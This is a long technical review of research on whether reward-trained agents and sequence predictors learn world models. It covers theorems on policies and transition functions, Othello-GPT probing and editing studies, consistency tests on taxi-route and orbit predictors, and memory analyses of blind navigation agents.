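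All of these goals are prediction questions with a reward for the right answer. Once the robot has bet on the number of successes, nothing else it does takes any skill. So the theorems show that an agent that answers enough questions about transitions well must have information about transitions, whatever training produced it. They don't show that ordinary rewards depend on answering such questions. Nayebi says explicitly that what an agent must represent depends on the tasks, and that no theorem can prove it must make distinctions that are irrelevant to its goals.

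### What a single reward reveals

Most game-playing agents have one goal: to win or score as many points as possible. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) works out how much such an agent's policy reveals about its environment. Below, n is the number of states and m is the number of actions.

A deterministic policy without memory is a table with one action for each state, so there are mⁿ possible policies. The observer begins by treating every possible transition function as equally likely, and then learns which policy is optimal for a known reward. Harwood and colleagues prove that each policy is optimal in an equal share of the environments. If you swap the effects of two actions in some of the states, you turn an environment in which one policy is best into one in which another is, and the swap preserves volume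 in the space of environments. They also prove that ties between policies have zero probability. Learning the optimal policy therefore leaves a fraction 1/mⁿ of the environments, and the information gained is

log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits

This holds for any reward that depends only on the state and isn't the same in every state, whether the agent maximises a discounted sum, a long-run average or a sum over a fixed number of steps. When there is only one step, a minor condition on the starting state also applies.

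For 20 states and 5 actions, the policy gives about 46 bits. The transition function has 100 state-action pairs, each with 20 probabilities that sum to 1, so it has 19 free numbers per pair and 1,900 in total. At 5 bits per number, the whole function would take 9,500 bits. An observer would need more than 200 policies, each optimal for a different reward, to get that many bits, even if no two policies revealed any of the same information. This helps explain why an observer needs to set so many goals to recover the transition function.

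The 46 bits are also mostly information about which actions work better than others. The formula covers an agent that looks only one step ahead, as long as it might start in any state, yet Richens and colleagues prove that such agents' choices put no bound on any transition probability. Both results hold. If driving forward is the robot's best way to reach the kitchen, this rules out every environment in which another action works better, but driving forward might still succeed 80% of the time or only 8%.

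The figure n log₂ m depends on what the observer believes beforehand. If the observer treats all transition functions as equally likely, learning about one state reveals nothing about the others. In a real building, however, driving forward works much the same way in every room. Harwood and colleagues extend the result to any starting beliefs that treat the actions as interchangeable. For other beliefs, n log₂ m is only a maximum. For example, an observer who already knows what "forward" does will learn less from seeing the robot use it.

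Their proof also requires a fully observable environment and an exactly optimal policy. They leave nearly optimal agents and agents with memory to future work, but these agents matter most for understanding what reward training produces.

### From the policy to the network

An agent's choices may reveal little about its environment when it is trained on a single reward. The corridor agent, which earns reward for standing on square 5, always moves towards that square. This is optimal whether its moves always work or fail nine times out of ten, so nobody could learn the failure rate from its choices. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't apply to this agent because it can't be given another goal.

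The theorem requires competence at goals that the observer chooses, including pointless ones such as returning to the same position 50 times and counting what happens next. Competence at the smaller goals involved in winning a complicated game, such as taking a corner in Othello or limiting the opponent's moves, is not enough. A network trained only to win has no input for a goal chosen by the observer and has never been rewarded for pursuing one. An agent that can follow a wide range of instructions comes closer to meeting the theorem's condition.

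Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. In their sense of "general", this follows if "model-free" means having no world model, but not if it has its usual meaning. Model-free training might produce an agent that is competent at all the required goals, and that agent's policy would then determine the transition function. The theorem doesn't show whether reward training produces such agents.

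The policy "contains" a model in the sense that its choices are enough to calculate the transition probabilities. An agent could pass the test by storing, for each of the 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, the threshold at which it should change its bet. This list is a table of transition probabilities in another notation, so it would be strange to deny that the agent has the information.

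A neural network could give the same answers without such a list. It might not encode the probability of getting from the hall to the kitchen in any single place, or in any activity that a simple probe could read. It might also work out that probability only when given a goal that tests for it, and never when choosing a route to the charger. This is why Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it.

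Harwood and colleagues likewise make no claim about the form of any internal model. Their n log₂ m bits are exactly the number needed to write down the policy, so a list of 20 stored actions already contains all 46 bits. The robot that stores a good turn for every location, but nothing about where any turn leads, would be consistent with their theorem.

The environment may also differ from the agent's view of it. The method recovers the environment's true transition probabilities to the extent that the agent performs well. Richens and colleagues show that it can instead recover the agent's own, possibly mistaken, model if the agent performs well as judged by that model. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be used as evidence that one exists.

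### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that people often take to mean that any good controller of a system must have a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. The usual reading treats this policy as the model.

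However, a deterministic policy can take the same action in every state. A robot whose only job is to keep a lamp off could do that job perfectly by pressing the "off" button at every step without looking. Its policy doesn't distinguish one state of the room from another, so it is hard to see in what sense it models the room.

Nayebi connects this weakness to short horizons. A constant policy can be good enough when only the next step matters, but it fails when goals require accurate judgments about many steps. The newer theorems improve on Conant and Ashby's by assuming the agent is competent at tasks on which no constant policy can do well, so they apply to far fewer agents.

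### Changing the environment instead of the goal

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a similar result for agents that have one objective but must cope with changes to the environment. It shows that an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model, a model of which variables influence which, and with what probabilities.

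Suppose a doctor has to decide which patients to isolate, and infection and fever usually occur together. The hospital then gives everyone a drug that lowers fever. The drug won't change the number of infected patients if infection causes fever, but it would reduce that number if fever caused infection. Both possibilities can fit the original patient records equally well, but they call for different decisions once the drug is in use. A doctor who knows about the drug, and keeps making good decisions under this and every similar change, must have the direction of cause and effect right.

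The proof resembles inferring a probability from bets. An observer mixes changes in varying proportions and notes the mixture at which the best decision switches. For almost all environments, these mixtures determine the causal structure and its probabilities. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in what the observer infers grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect.

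The theorem applies only to agents that can cope with changes to every relevant variable, including ones they can't observe, though the proof allows them to know what has changed. It also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment. For example, it covers deciding whether to isolate a patient, which doesn't change whether the patient is already infected, but not driving a robot forward, which changes where the robot is. This excludes nearly all of the reward-trained agents discussed here. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this restriction. They also warn that training on a simple reward signal may not produce a causal model, even if the agent has an incentive to learn one, because the training data may not contain enough information to tell cause from effect.

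Richens and colleagues combine the two theorems to conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. An agent that knows the transition function can plan for any goal. But the transition function may not determine whether one part of the state influences another within the same time step, and an agent may need to know this when someone changes one of those parts.

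The causal theorem is also the source of their worry that intervention experiments risk circular reasoning. But the theorem supports this worry only for agents that respond well to every change, whereas an experiment makes specific changes, such as editing one square of a network's encoded board.

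## Evidence from models trained to predict sequences

Othello-GPT is a good standard for judging claims about reward-trained agents because its input is only the names of the squares where players placed their discs. To encode the board, it has to compute which discs those moves turned over.

In the original study, Li and colleagues first checked whether the network had memorised games. They trained a copy on 20 million random games that never began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. On ordinary games, its top-ranked move was illegal only 0.02% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memory for particular games can't explain that, so they examined the network's internals.

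### Finding the board

The linear probes, which had to label each square black, white or empty, were wrong at least 20% of the time on the trained network and about 27% of the time on an untrained one. Two-layer probes did far better, with the 1.7% error mentioned earlier, but they can do some of the computing themselves.

The interventions were more convincing. Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activity partway through a game until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They repeated the edit in several successive layers, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board allowed eight moves, they took the network's top eight and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves left out. Over 1,000 edits, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activity alone. In another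 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. This second result is more impressive because no training game could have led to such a board.

The same kind of edit showed which squares affected a given prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares also affected the prediction, presumably because an expert's choice of move depends on them.

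Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. The random-game network encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the current player, not as black or white. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. No linear rule can convert this encoding to black or white, but the two-layer probes had been doing so.

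With the new labels, a linear probe got 99.6% of squares right at the best layer. A linear probe for black and white reached only 75%, and guessing the most likely content of each square at each point in the game gave 61.8%. Editing also became simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added a fixed "mine" direction for that square to the activity in every layer. The predictions then contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc left 0.02 errors on average.

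A probe can still score well by picking up simple facts about the moves. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) predicted the colour of each square from who placed the disc there, ignoring captures, and was right for 80% of squares. The linear black-and-white probe scored only 74% in the same comparison, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks captures. The "mine" and "yours" probe beats this baseline, closing 92% of the gap between it and a perfect score.

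Nanda and colleagues also traced part of the computation. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about which squares players have used, after which a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Later layers encode which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting this "flipped" signal for one disc shifted the predictions towards those for a board where that disc had not been flipped, reducing errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

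In the second half of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board state. Few squares are empty by then, and most of them are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough to predict them. Yet editing the network's internal representation of the board late in the game still changed its predictions as expected, so the network seems to use this representation alongside other methods.

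### Other networks and other rules

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the same two collections of Othello games. When trained on all the random games, every model ranked an illegal move first less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

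Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear mapping that would align one model's activity with another's, rather than probing for the board. After alignment, the similarity between pairs of models trained on random games ranged from 73% to 97%. Their claim that this is stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes is hard to accept, because the aligned models had learned from only 20,000 games, and at that stage between 27% and 38% of their top-ranked moves were illegal. Two networks could have similar activity because both encode which squares are occupied, even if neither gets the captures right.

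Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, changed the rules of Othello so that the same list of moves can lead to different boards. In one variant, a move turns over only the outermost two discs of a captured line, and in another it removes captured discs from the board. They trained single networks on pairs of games and found that each network used mostly the same board representation for both games. A direction found by probing on ordinary Othello could edit the network's representation of a variant's board nearly as well as a direction found by probing on that variant.

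They also trained a network on both ordinary Othello and a copy of the game with the square names scrambled. The probe directions for the two games at first looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03, where 1 would mean identical. After a single rotation in each layer, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for randomly shuffled directions, which shows that the network had learned the same structure separately for each game.

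When the moves so far fit the rules of two games, the network's predictions have to account for both. Chawla and colleagues found activity in the middle layers that encodes which game is being played, and they could change it to control which rules the network applied. The two games differ in how a move changes the board, so this is evidence about how the network represents the effects of moves as well as the positions of the discs.

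Chess gives similar results for board state. Li and colleagues built on earlier work by Toshniwal and others, whose chess-trained language models predicted legal moves so well that they appeared to track the board. In 2024 Adam Karvonen examined the internals of chess-playing language models, and Chawla and colleagues cite his work as finding comparable representations of the board. Unlike Othello discs, chess pieces come in six kinds and move around the board, so the result doesn't depend on a peculiarity of Othello.

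### Does a collection of local rules count?

In 2024 Jennifer Lin and others argued that Othello-GPT had learned "a bag of heuristics". One neuron they described marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. This is often right, but if D4 is empty and A4 was legal because of another line, the move flips nothing in that row, and other parts of the network have to correct the mistake.

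Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules systematically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts how active the neuron is. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, which helps turn the board into legal moves, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activity. Replacing these neurons with their trees kept the network's accuracy high, but removing them reduced it sharply.

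More targeted removals had a smaller effect. Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a particular diagonal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell by an average of 0.062 when that pattern made it legal and 0.031 when a different pattern did. The probability fell below 1% of its original value in only 7.7% of cases, so other mechanisms must support the same moves.

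These findings are compatible with a world model in the sense of a state representation. The network's activity can encode the board accurately whether the network computes it with one general rule or thousands of special-case rules. Othello's rules are also local, since a capture depends on a single line of discs. A transformer has no loop that applies one rule to every square, as a program would, so it may need separate neurons for separate squares.

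An important test of a world model is whether its rules still give consistent answers in positions unlike those in training. The network trained on random games does well on this test, as the edits to unreachable boards showed. A set of rules that worked only for familiar openings would be much less of a world model.

In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) examined how far the network encodes the rules themselves. They trained linear probes that accurately distinguished legal moves from three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, capturing nothing, and moving out of turn. They also tried a method that needs no labels, which measures how far the network's activity moves from one turn to the next. Given a random legal move and a random illegal one, this method ranked the illegal move as more suspicious 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. They left causal tests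 to future work, so it isn't clear that the network uses any of this information when it predicts.

The evidence about transitions covers only moves that have already been played. Othello-GPT updates its board after such a move, and the "flipped" signal is part of that update. Predicting random legal moves doesn't require it to encode the board that each possible move would produce, and these experiments don't show that it compares such boards. Planning wouldn't improve its predictions, because its training data doesn't favor any legal move over another.

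### A probability distribution as a point in space

In Othello, the moves determine the board exactly. When a sequence leaves the underlying state uncertain, the ideal summary is a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in transformers trained on sequences from random processes with hidden states.

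Take a process with three hidden states, A, B and C. A belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so two of them determine the third, and we can draw every belief as a point in a flat triangle. Certainty about A is one corner, and complete ignorance is the centre. If a network's activity contains the sum

b(A) × v₁ + b(B) × v₂ + b(C) × v₃

where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are three fixed directions, then the same triangle lies inside its activity. With corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), a belief of 50% in A, 20% in B and 30% in C is the point (0.2, 0.3). A linear probe can find the triangle by learning which directions to look along.

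Each new symbol moves the belief to another point, according to the update rule for that symbol. If there are three symbols, the rules map the triangle onto three smaller, distorted copies of itself. The next symbol produces copies within those copies, and so on. For some processes, the reachable beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

Shai and colleagues calculated this fractal in advance, then found a linear projection of the network's final activity that closely resembled it. The resemblance is striking because the pattern is specific. The pattern also contains more information than is needed to predict the next symbol, since two beliefs can give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. However, the processes have no actions, so a belief covers only what will happen without an agent acting. The projection also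 does not show that the network uses the belief.

### Simulators that predict video games

IRIS and DIAMOND are closer to reinforcement learning. Both are networks trained to predict the upcoming frames of a video game so that an agent can learn from simulated experience. Like Ha and Schmidhuber's predictor, they are transition models by design, and the open question is how they represent the game's state.

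Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed both on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Probe results are given as R², where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse. In Breakout, linear probes recovered the paddle's position and the game score almost perfectly from both networks. But linear probes also recovered them from the raw pixels, with R² above 0.998, so these results don't show what the networks learned.

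The ball is a better test. Probes for its horizontal position scored 0.85 on IRIS and 0.81 on DIAMOND, compared with −1.31 on raw pixels and −1.21 on an untrained network. Probes for its vertical position scored only 0.58 on IRIS and 0.57 on DIAMOND. In Pong, which has no bricks, probes for the ball's position scored 0.95 or more on both networks.

In IRIS, however, most of this comes from the part that compresses each frame into 16 symbols. The probe already scored 0.83 there, and the transformer that predicts the next symbols added only 0.02. Explicit training to predict the future therefore barely improved the encoding of the ball's current position. It may have improved the encoding of the ball's speed and direction, which a simulator also needs, but Zhang did not probe for either.

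Zhang then shifted IRIS's activity along the probe's directions and found that larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97. This is much weaker evidence than the Othello edits, because a large shift in almost any direction might disturb the predictions, and Zhang measured only the size of the change. The Othello researchers checked that the new predictions were right for the edited board. An equivalent test here would move the encoded ball to the left and check whether IRIS predicted it further left in the next frame.

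### Legal turns on an impossible map

The main challenge to these findings comes from tests of whether a network's predictions are consistent with one another. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) begins with a version of Connect Four that shows how misleading good predictions can be. The board has seven columns and 1,000 rows, and players drop discs until it is full. A program that ignores the game and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

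A better test uses longer continuations. Two sequences lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations can follow both.

Vafa and colleagues applied this to taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sequence contained a start, a destination and the turns between them, such as north or east. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths that imitated traffic, and a third from random walks. All three performed very well by the usual measures, and 97% of the routes produced by the first were the shortest possible.

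| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds current intersection | Same continuations after two ways to one state | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The last two columns suggest otherwise. To create detours, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. A driver with a coherent map would find another way, but with detours at 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%.

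They also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Even the random-walk network's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Random errors would not explain this, because when they added errors at the same rate to routes from the real map, the reconstruction was much closer to Manhattan.

The fourth column's scores come from a strict test. A pair of routes failed if even one of 30 sampled continuations included a turn to which the network gave less than 1% probability after the other route. If each continuation independently had a 98% chance of passing, a pair would still fail about 45% of the time, since 0.98³⁰ is about 0.55. The random-walk network's score of 50% is therefore compatible with fairly consistent predictions, and 97% of its routes remained valid with detours at half of all turns. The sharp drop in valid routes from the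 other two networks under detours is harder to attribute to the strictness of the test.

The two original Othello networks scored very differently on these tests. The random-game network treated different routes to the same board alike 98% of the time, and the championship network did so 0% of the time. The 1% threshold probably exaggerates this difference, because a network that predicts expert games should give many legal but bad moves a very low probability, whereas every legal move in a random game has a sizeable one. But the random-game network also did much better on the detour test, which uses only the top-ranked move. When random legal moves were substituted 10% of the time, it completed 97% of games legally, compared with 5% for the championship network.

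In both settings, the networks trained on a wide variety of situations did better. The random walks also supplied far more data than the shortest routes, so quantity may have helped. Quantity and size can't be the whole explanation, because the network trained on routes with traffic did worst. It had as many weights as the random-walk network (1.5 billion) and more than ten times as many training routes as the shortest-route network.

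### Planets without gravity

A network might also do well on its original task without learning anything useful for another. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which follows directly from the masses and positions.

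The force predictions were poor. To find the law they implied, Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the masses divided by the square of the distance. Across five samples of solar systems, the program found five different nonsensical formulas, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The program found Newton's law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true state as input.

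They tested Othello predictors in a similar way. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the networks on a few examples and checked how they labeled other games. A network that relied on the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position. Transformers trained to predict moves did this no more consistently than untrained ones, with scores of 0.70 and 0.71. The trained transformers were also more likely to give different boards the same answer, particularly when the boards allowed the same legal moves.

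This is compatible with a probe that gets 99.6% of squares right, because further training tests which of the available information the network most readily builds on. The random labels are also a severe test, because boards that differ by a single disc may have opposite labels. A network could encode every square and still generalise from one board to similar ones.

The grouping by legal moves makes sense, because predicting the next move doesn't always require the whole board. A transformer can also look back at the whole list of moves at every turn, so it doesn't have to carry a complete board forward. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examines why Othello networks encode squares that don't affect the next move. It attributes this partly to "pre-caching", in which the network computes something that later predictions will use, and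 partly to different predictions sharing the same circuits. On this account, the full board representation is a by-product of making many predictions with one set of weights, which could explain why it exists but is fragile.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the planetary result is due more to the set-up than to training on prediction. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so the network began with no information about which bins were close together in space. Even after training, a linear readout of position from the symbols had an R² of only 0.86, and a network without an accurate measure of distance is unlikely to learn a law that depends on it.

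Liu and colleagues gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. What the network learned depended on how many earlier positions it was given. With 100, probes recovered the shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they recovered the force better than the shape, with an R² of 0.999 for the force. The longer history led to a model like Kepler's, which describes orbits as ellipses, and the shorter one to a model like Newton's, which explains them by a force.

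The Kepler-like network predicted more accurately than the Newton-like one. This undermines the idea that better prediction must lead a network to the underlying law, since it can predict an orbit well by fitting an ellipse. The reply also leaves part of the challenge unanswered. Liu and colleagues used a single planet and a fixed gravitational strength, so their networks never had to learn how the force depends on mass. They also looked for the force with probes, and did not test whether the Newton-like network would do better on a new task.

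### The standard for an agent

The Othello network trained on random games remains the strongest evidence that sequence predictors represent state. It encodes the board, which is missing from its input, far better than an untrained network or a simple record of who moved where, and its predictions change correctly when researchers edit the encoded board. There is no comparable evidence for a general transition model. The networks update their state after each move, but whether those updates are coherent as a whole depends heavily on the training data, and an accurate predictor may rely on a description that is useless for anything except prediction.

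This makes the comparison with reward-trained agents harder. Predictors trained on random games and random walks had to handle almost any situation. As an agent becomes skilled, it sees mostly situations that skilled play leads to, so its experience comes to resemble the championship games and the shortest routes. If it then fails a test of coherence, the cause could be the reward signal or the kind of narrow experience that made two of the taxi networks fail, even though they were trained without reward.

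## Memory and maps in agents that see only part of their world

The closest reward-trained counterpart to Othello-GPT is an agent that can't observe the layout of its surroundings and has to infer it from what happens when the agent moves.

### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to reach a given point in virtual copies of real houses. At each step, an agent moves forward 25 centimetres, turns 10 degrees left or right, or stops. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal. It receives the goal's coordinates, its position and heading relative to where it started, its previous action and a signal when it is close to the goal. It has no camera, touch sensor or other way to detect a wall in advance.

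The agent's sensors supply its position without error, but it lacks information about the building. If it tries to move forward and its position hardly changes, it has hit something, and it can store that fact only in its memory. The memory is a recurrent network whose state is a list of 3,072 numbers, and nothing in its design resembles a map.

Training was model-free, with no auxiliary prediction loss. The agent earned 2.5 for stopping at the goal. At every other step, it earned the reduction in its remaining distance to the goal, minus a small time penalty. The simulator measured that distance along the shortest walkable route, so the reward depended on where the walls were. These rewards gave the agent much more information than a single reward at the end of each journey would have. The agent was tested without reward on 1,008 journeys in 18 houses it had never visited.

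After about 2 billion steps of training, the blind agent reached the goal in 95.1% of test journeys. The researchers also scored its routes, dividing the length of the shortest route by the length of the route taken for each success and counting each failure as zero. The agent scored 62.9%, about what it would score if it always reached the goal but walked 16 metres when 10 would do. A hand-written rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall it meets scored 46%, even though the researchers gave it the better direction around each wall. In another study, an agent with a depth camera succeeded about as often (94.0%) but scored 83.0% for its routes.

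Wijmans and colleagues also trained the same kind of network in a single house, using coordinates fixed to the building. It learned almost perfect shortest paths there but failed every journey in a new house. In a single house with fixed coordinates, the agent needs to know only its position and goal to choose a good action, so it can learn routes without discovering walls as it goes. The same architecture and reward therefore produced either memorised routes or a general way of exploring, depending on the training environment.

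### Moving one agent's memory into another

To find out how far back the agent's memory mattered, the researchers rebuilt that memory at each step from only the most recent observations. With a single observation, the agent almost never reached the goal. Its performance improved as the memory covered more steps, up to about 1,000, in which the agent travels 89 metres on average. Because this test changes the memory of the navigating agent itself, it is good evidence that the agent uses old information. The test also puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation, with a memory that begins in the middle of a journey, and this could itself hurt performance. But agents trained with a memory of 256 steps, the most the researchers could manage, also did worse than the agent with unlimited memory.

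Some of the memory's contents are easy to read. A linear probe was 98% accurate at detecting whether the last action had caused a collision, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe restricted to ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers still reached 96%. The agent has no collision sensor, so it has to infer collisions from how far it moved. However, that requires only two successive positions and the action between them, not a map of the house.

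The transplant experiment tested for something closer to a map. One agent travelled from the start to the goal. A second agent with the same architecture then made the same journey, but started with the first agent's final memory instead of an empty one. The researchers had trained the second agent separately, by reward, to navigate with such memories. In new houses, the second agent's routes scored 85.0% and the first agent's scored 62.9%.

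That difference of 22 points exaggerates the effect, because the second agent attempted only the journeys that the first had completed. Leaving out the failures would raise the first agent's score to about 66%. In a fairer comparison, second agents given the trained agent's memory scored 13 points higher than those that started with an empty memory or with the memory of an untrained network that had followed the same route. The untrained network's memory was no better than an empty one.

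The memory was equally useful for the journey back from the goal to the start, so it isn't just a list of actions to repeat. The second agent also took shortcuts through places the first had never visited. Where the first agent's route had been less efficient than average, the second was typically 0.32 metres from the nearest point on that route, and 0.55 metres on the way back. These distances are only roughly one or two forward steps. Much of the improvement probably came from omitting detours. The researchers marked the detours in 216 journeys by hand and found at least one in 62% of them, with an average length of 101 steps. By their measure, the second agent removed more than twice as much of this extra travel as either control.

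### A map or a record of movement

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, marking where the agent could and couldn't walk within 2.5 metres of its path. The plans overlapped with the true ones by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for plans drawn from an untrained network's memory. Some of the trained agent's plans correctly showed walls it had never touched, such as the far side of a corridor.

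But the map may come from the decoder rather than the agent's memory. Suppose the memory held only a list of places where the agent had been, all of them walkable. A decoder trained on many houses could learn that a long, straight path usually runs along a corridor, and then draw a plausible floor plan from a memory that did not record any walls. The researchers partly accept this, noting that the decoder also needs general knowledge about houses to predict unvisited places. Because the decoder is a deep network, the floor plan does not meet Li and colleagues' requirement that a simple function be able to read out a world model. The collision signal, which a linear probe can read, comes closer to meeting it.

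A baseline with an untrained network doesn't settle the matter, as a study of much simpler tasks shows. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on families of tasks, so that each network had to adapt to a new task within a 20-step episode. In ten families, the task was to predict the next observation. In the other four, the network chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts and learned from reward. The researchers chose tasks whose Bayes-optimal strategy, which makes the best use of the evidence so far, they could calculate. For machines that either pay out or don't, this strategy depends only on the number of wins and losses on each machine. After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal strategy in both kinds of task.

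Mikulik and colleagues then trained a decoder to convert each network's memory into the quantities that the optimal strategy tracks. On the slot machines, the decoder often did about as well with untrained networks as with trained ones. The researchers suspect that a large random network gives almost every history its own state, so it acts as a complete record of its input. A strong decoder can then count the wins by itself. So they also checked whether the converted states led to the same choices, and concluded that only the trained networks computed similarly to the optimal strategy.

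The trained networks kept more information than they needed. The optimal strategy for predicting coin tosses treats heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as the same history, but a network may store them differently. The researchers point out that nothing in the training pushed the networks towards the smallest sufficient memory.

The blind agents' journeys can last hundreds of steps, and an untrained network apparently doesn't keep a usable record for that long, since its memory was useless to the second agent. But training might only have taught the agent to keep a better record of its path. A stronger baseline would be the same decoder trained on the full list of the agent's positions. If it drew equally good maps, the original result would show only that the memory preserves the path.

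The transplant answers this objection better, because it tests whether the memory helps with navigation. It doesn't answer it completely, because the second agent also learned to read the memory through long training, so it could itself be turning a record of movement into a shortcut. In a harder version, the second agent had no position or heading readings, only the memory and its own last action. It still often completed journeys of up to 5 metres, although its training included an extra reward for turning in the right direction. So the memory contains enough geometry to guide short journeys without further sensing.

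A more decisive test would be to insert a wall into the first agent's memory and see whether the agent walked around it. The edits to Othello-GPT's board were a test of this kind. Inserting a wall would require knowing how the memory encodes walls, and Wijmans and colleagues say they do not have a complete account of that.

### What the agents forget

The memory is also an imperfect record of the agent's movements. Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders to recover the agent's earlier positions from its memory. For positions 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when the decoders used a memory from a different journey. The errors were larger for positions on detours. An agent has little reason to remember every turn it took in a dead end, although it would help to remember that the way was blocked.

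Lambrechts and colleagues measured this kind of selection in environments where they could calculate the belief state exactly or approximately. They trained recurrent networks to estimate action values, then measured the mutual information between each network's memory and the belief state. Mutual information is the average number of bits one quantity reveals about another. If a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, a memory that always records the right place carries 1 bit about the treasure's location.

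One of their environments, the T-Maze, has this treasure. It lies above or below a crossroads at the end of a long corridor, and only the agent's first observation reveals which. The agent earns 4 points for finding it and loses 0.1 for bumping into a wall. As at the junction with the arrow, one bit is enough to act optimally but not to estimate values, which here also depend on the distance to the treasure. With a discount factor of 0.98, the treasure is worth about 1.5 points from 50 steps away and 3.3 from 10. The agent can't observe its position in the corridor, so it has to keep track of its progress.

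A corridor of length 50 has 51 positions and two possible treasure locations, making 102 states. Complete knowledge of the state is therefore log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits. The memories of the best networks carried an estimated 6.5 bits, and no network with fewer than 5 bits achieved the highest possible return. So these agents learned far more about the state than the single bit that optimal action requires, as the theory predicts for networks that must output values.

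In a second environment, Mountain Hike, the agent walks across a two-dimensional landscape and observes only a noisy measure of its altitude. In a variant, it also doesn't know which way it is facing. Across both environments and their variants, networks with more information about the belief tended to earn more reward. The correlation was 0.82 in the shorter T-Maze and between 0.53 and 0.60 in the other four cases.

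Some of this correlation could arise automatically. An agent that gets stuck near the start meets fewer states, so its memory has less to record. If it never leaves the first eight squares of the corridor, its memory can carry at most 4 bits about its state. However, when Lambrechts and colleagues repeated the measurement on histories produced by other policies, including completely random movement, the information still increased during training. Random movement doesn't improve with training, so the increase must have come from changes in the network. The information fell as they made the movement more random, which means the networks tracked the belief less well in unfamiliar histories.

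The researchers then added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. During training, the memory came to hold more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones. Both trends continued long after the agent had reached its best performance in the T-Maze. But the irrelevant information didn't disappear, and with four irrelevant variables, the memory still carried more bits about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them.

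This is the clearest evidence so far that reward training makes an agent keep the part of the state its task needs. A network trained to predict every observation would have to keep tracking the drifting variables, because their current values help predict the next readings. The agents here gradually stopped tracking them, even though the reward did not explicitly penalise remembering them.

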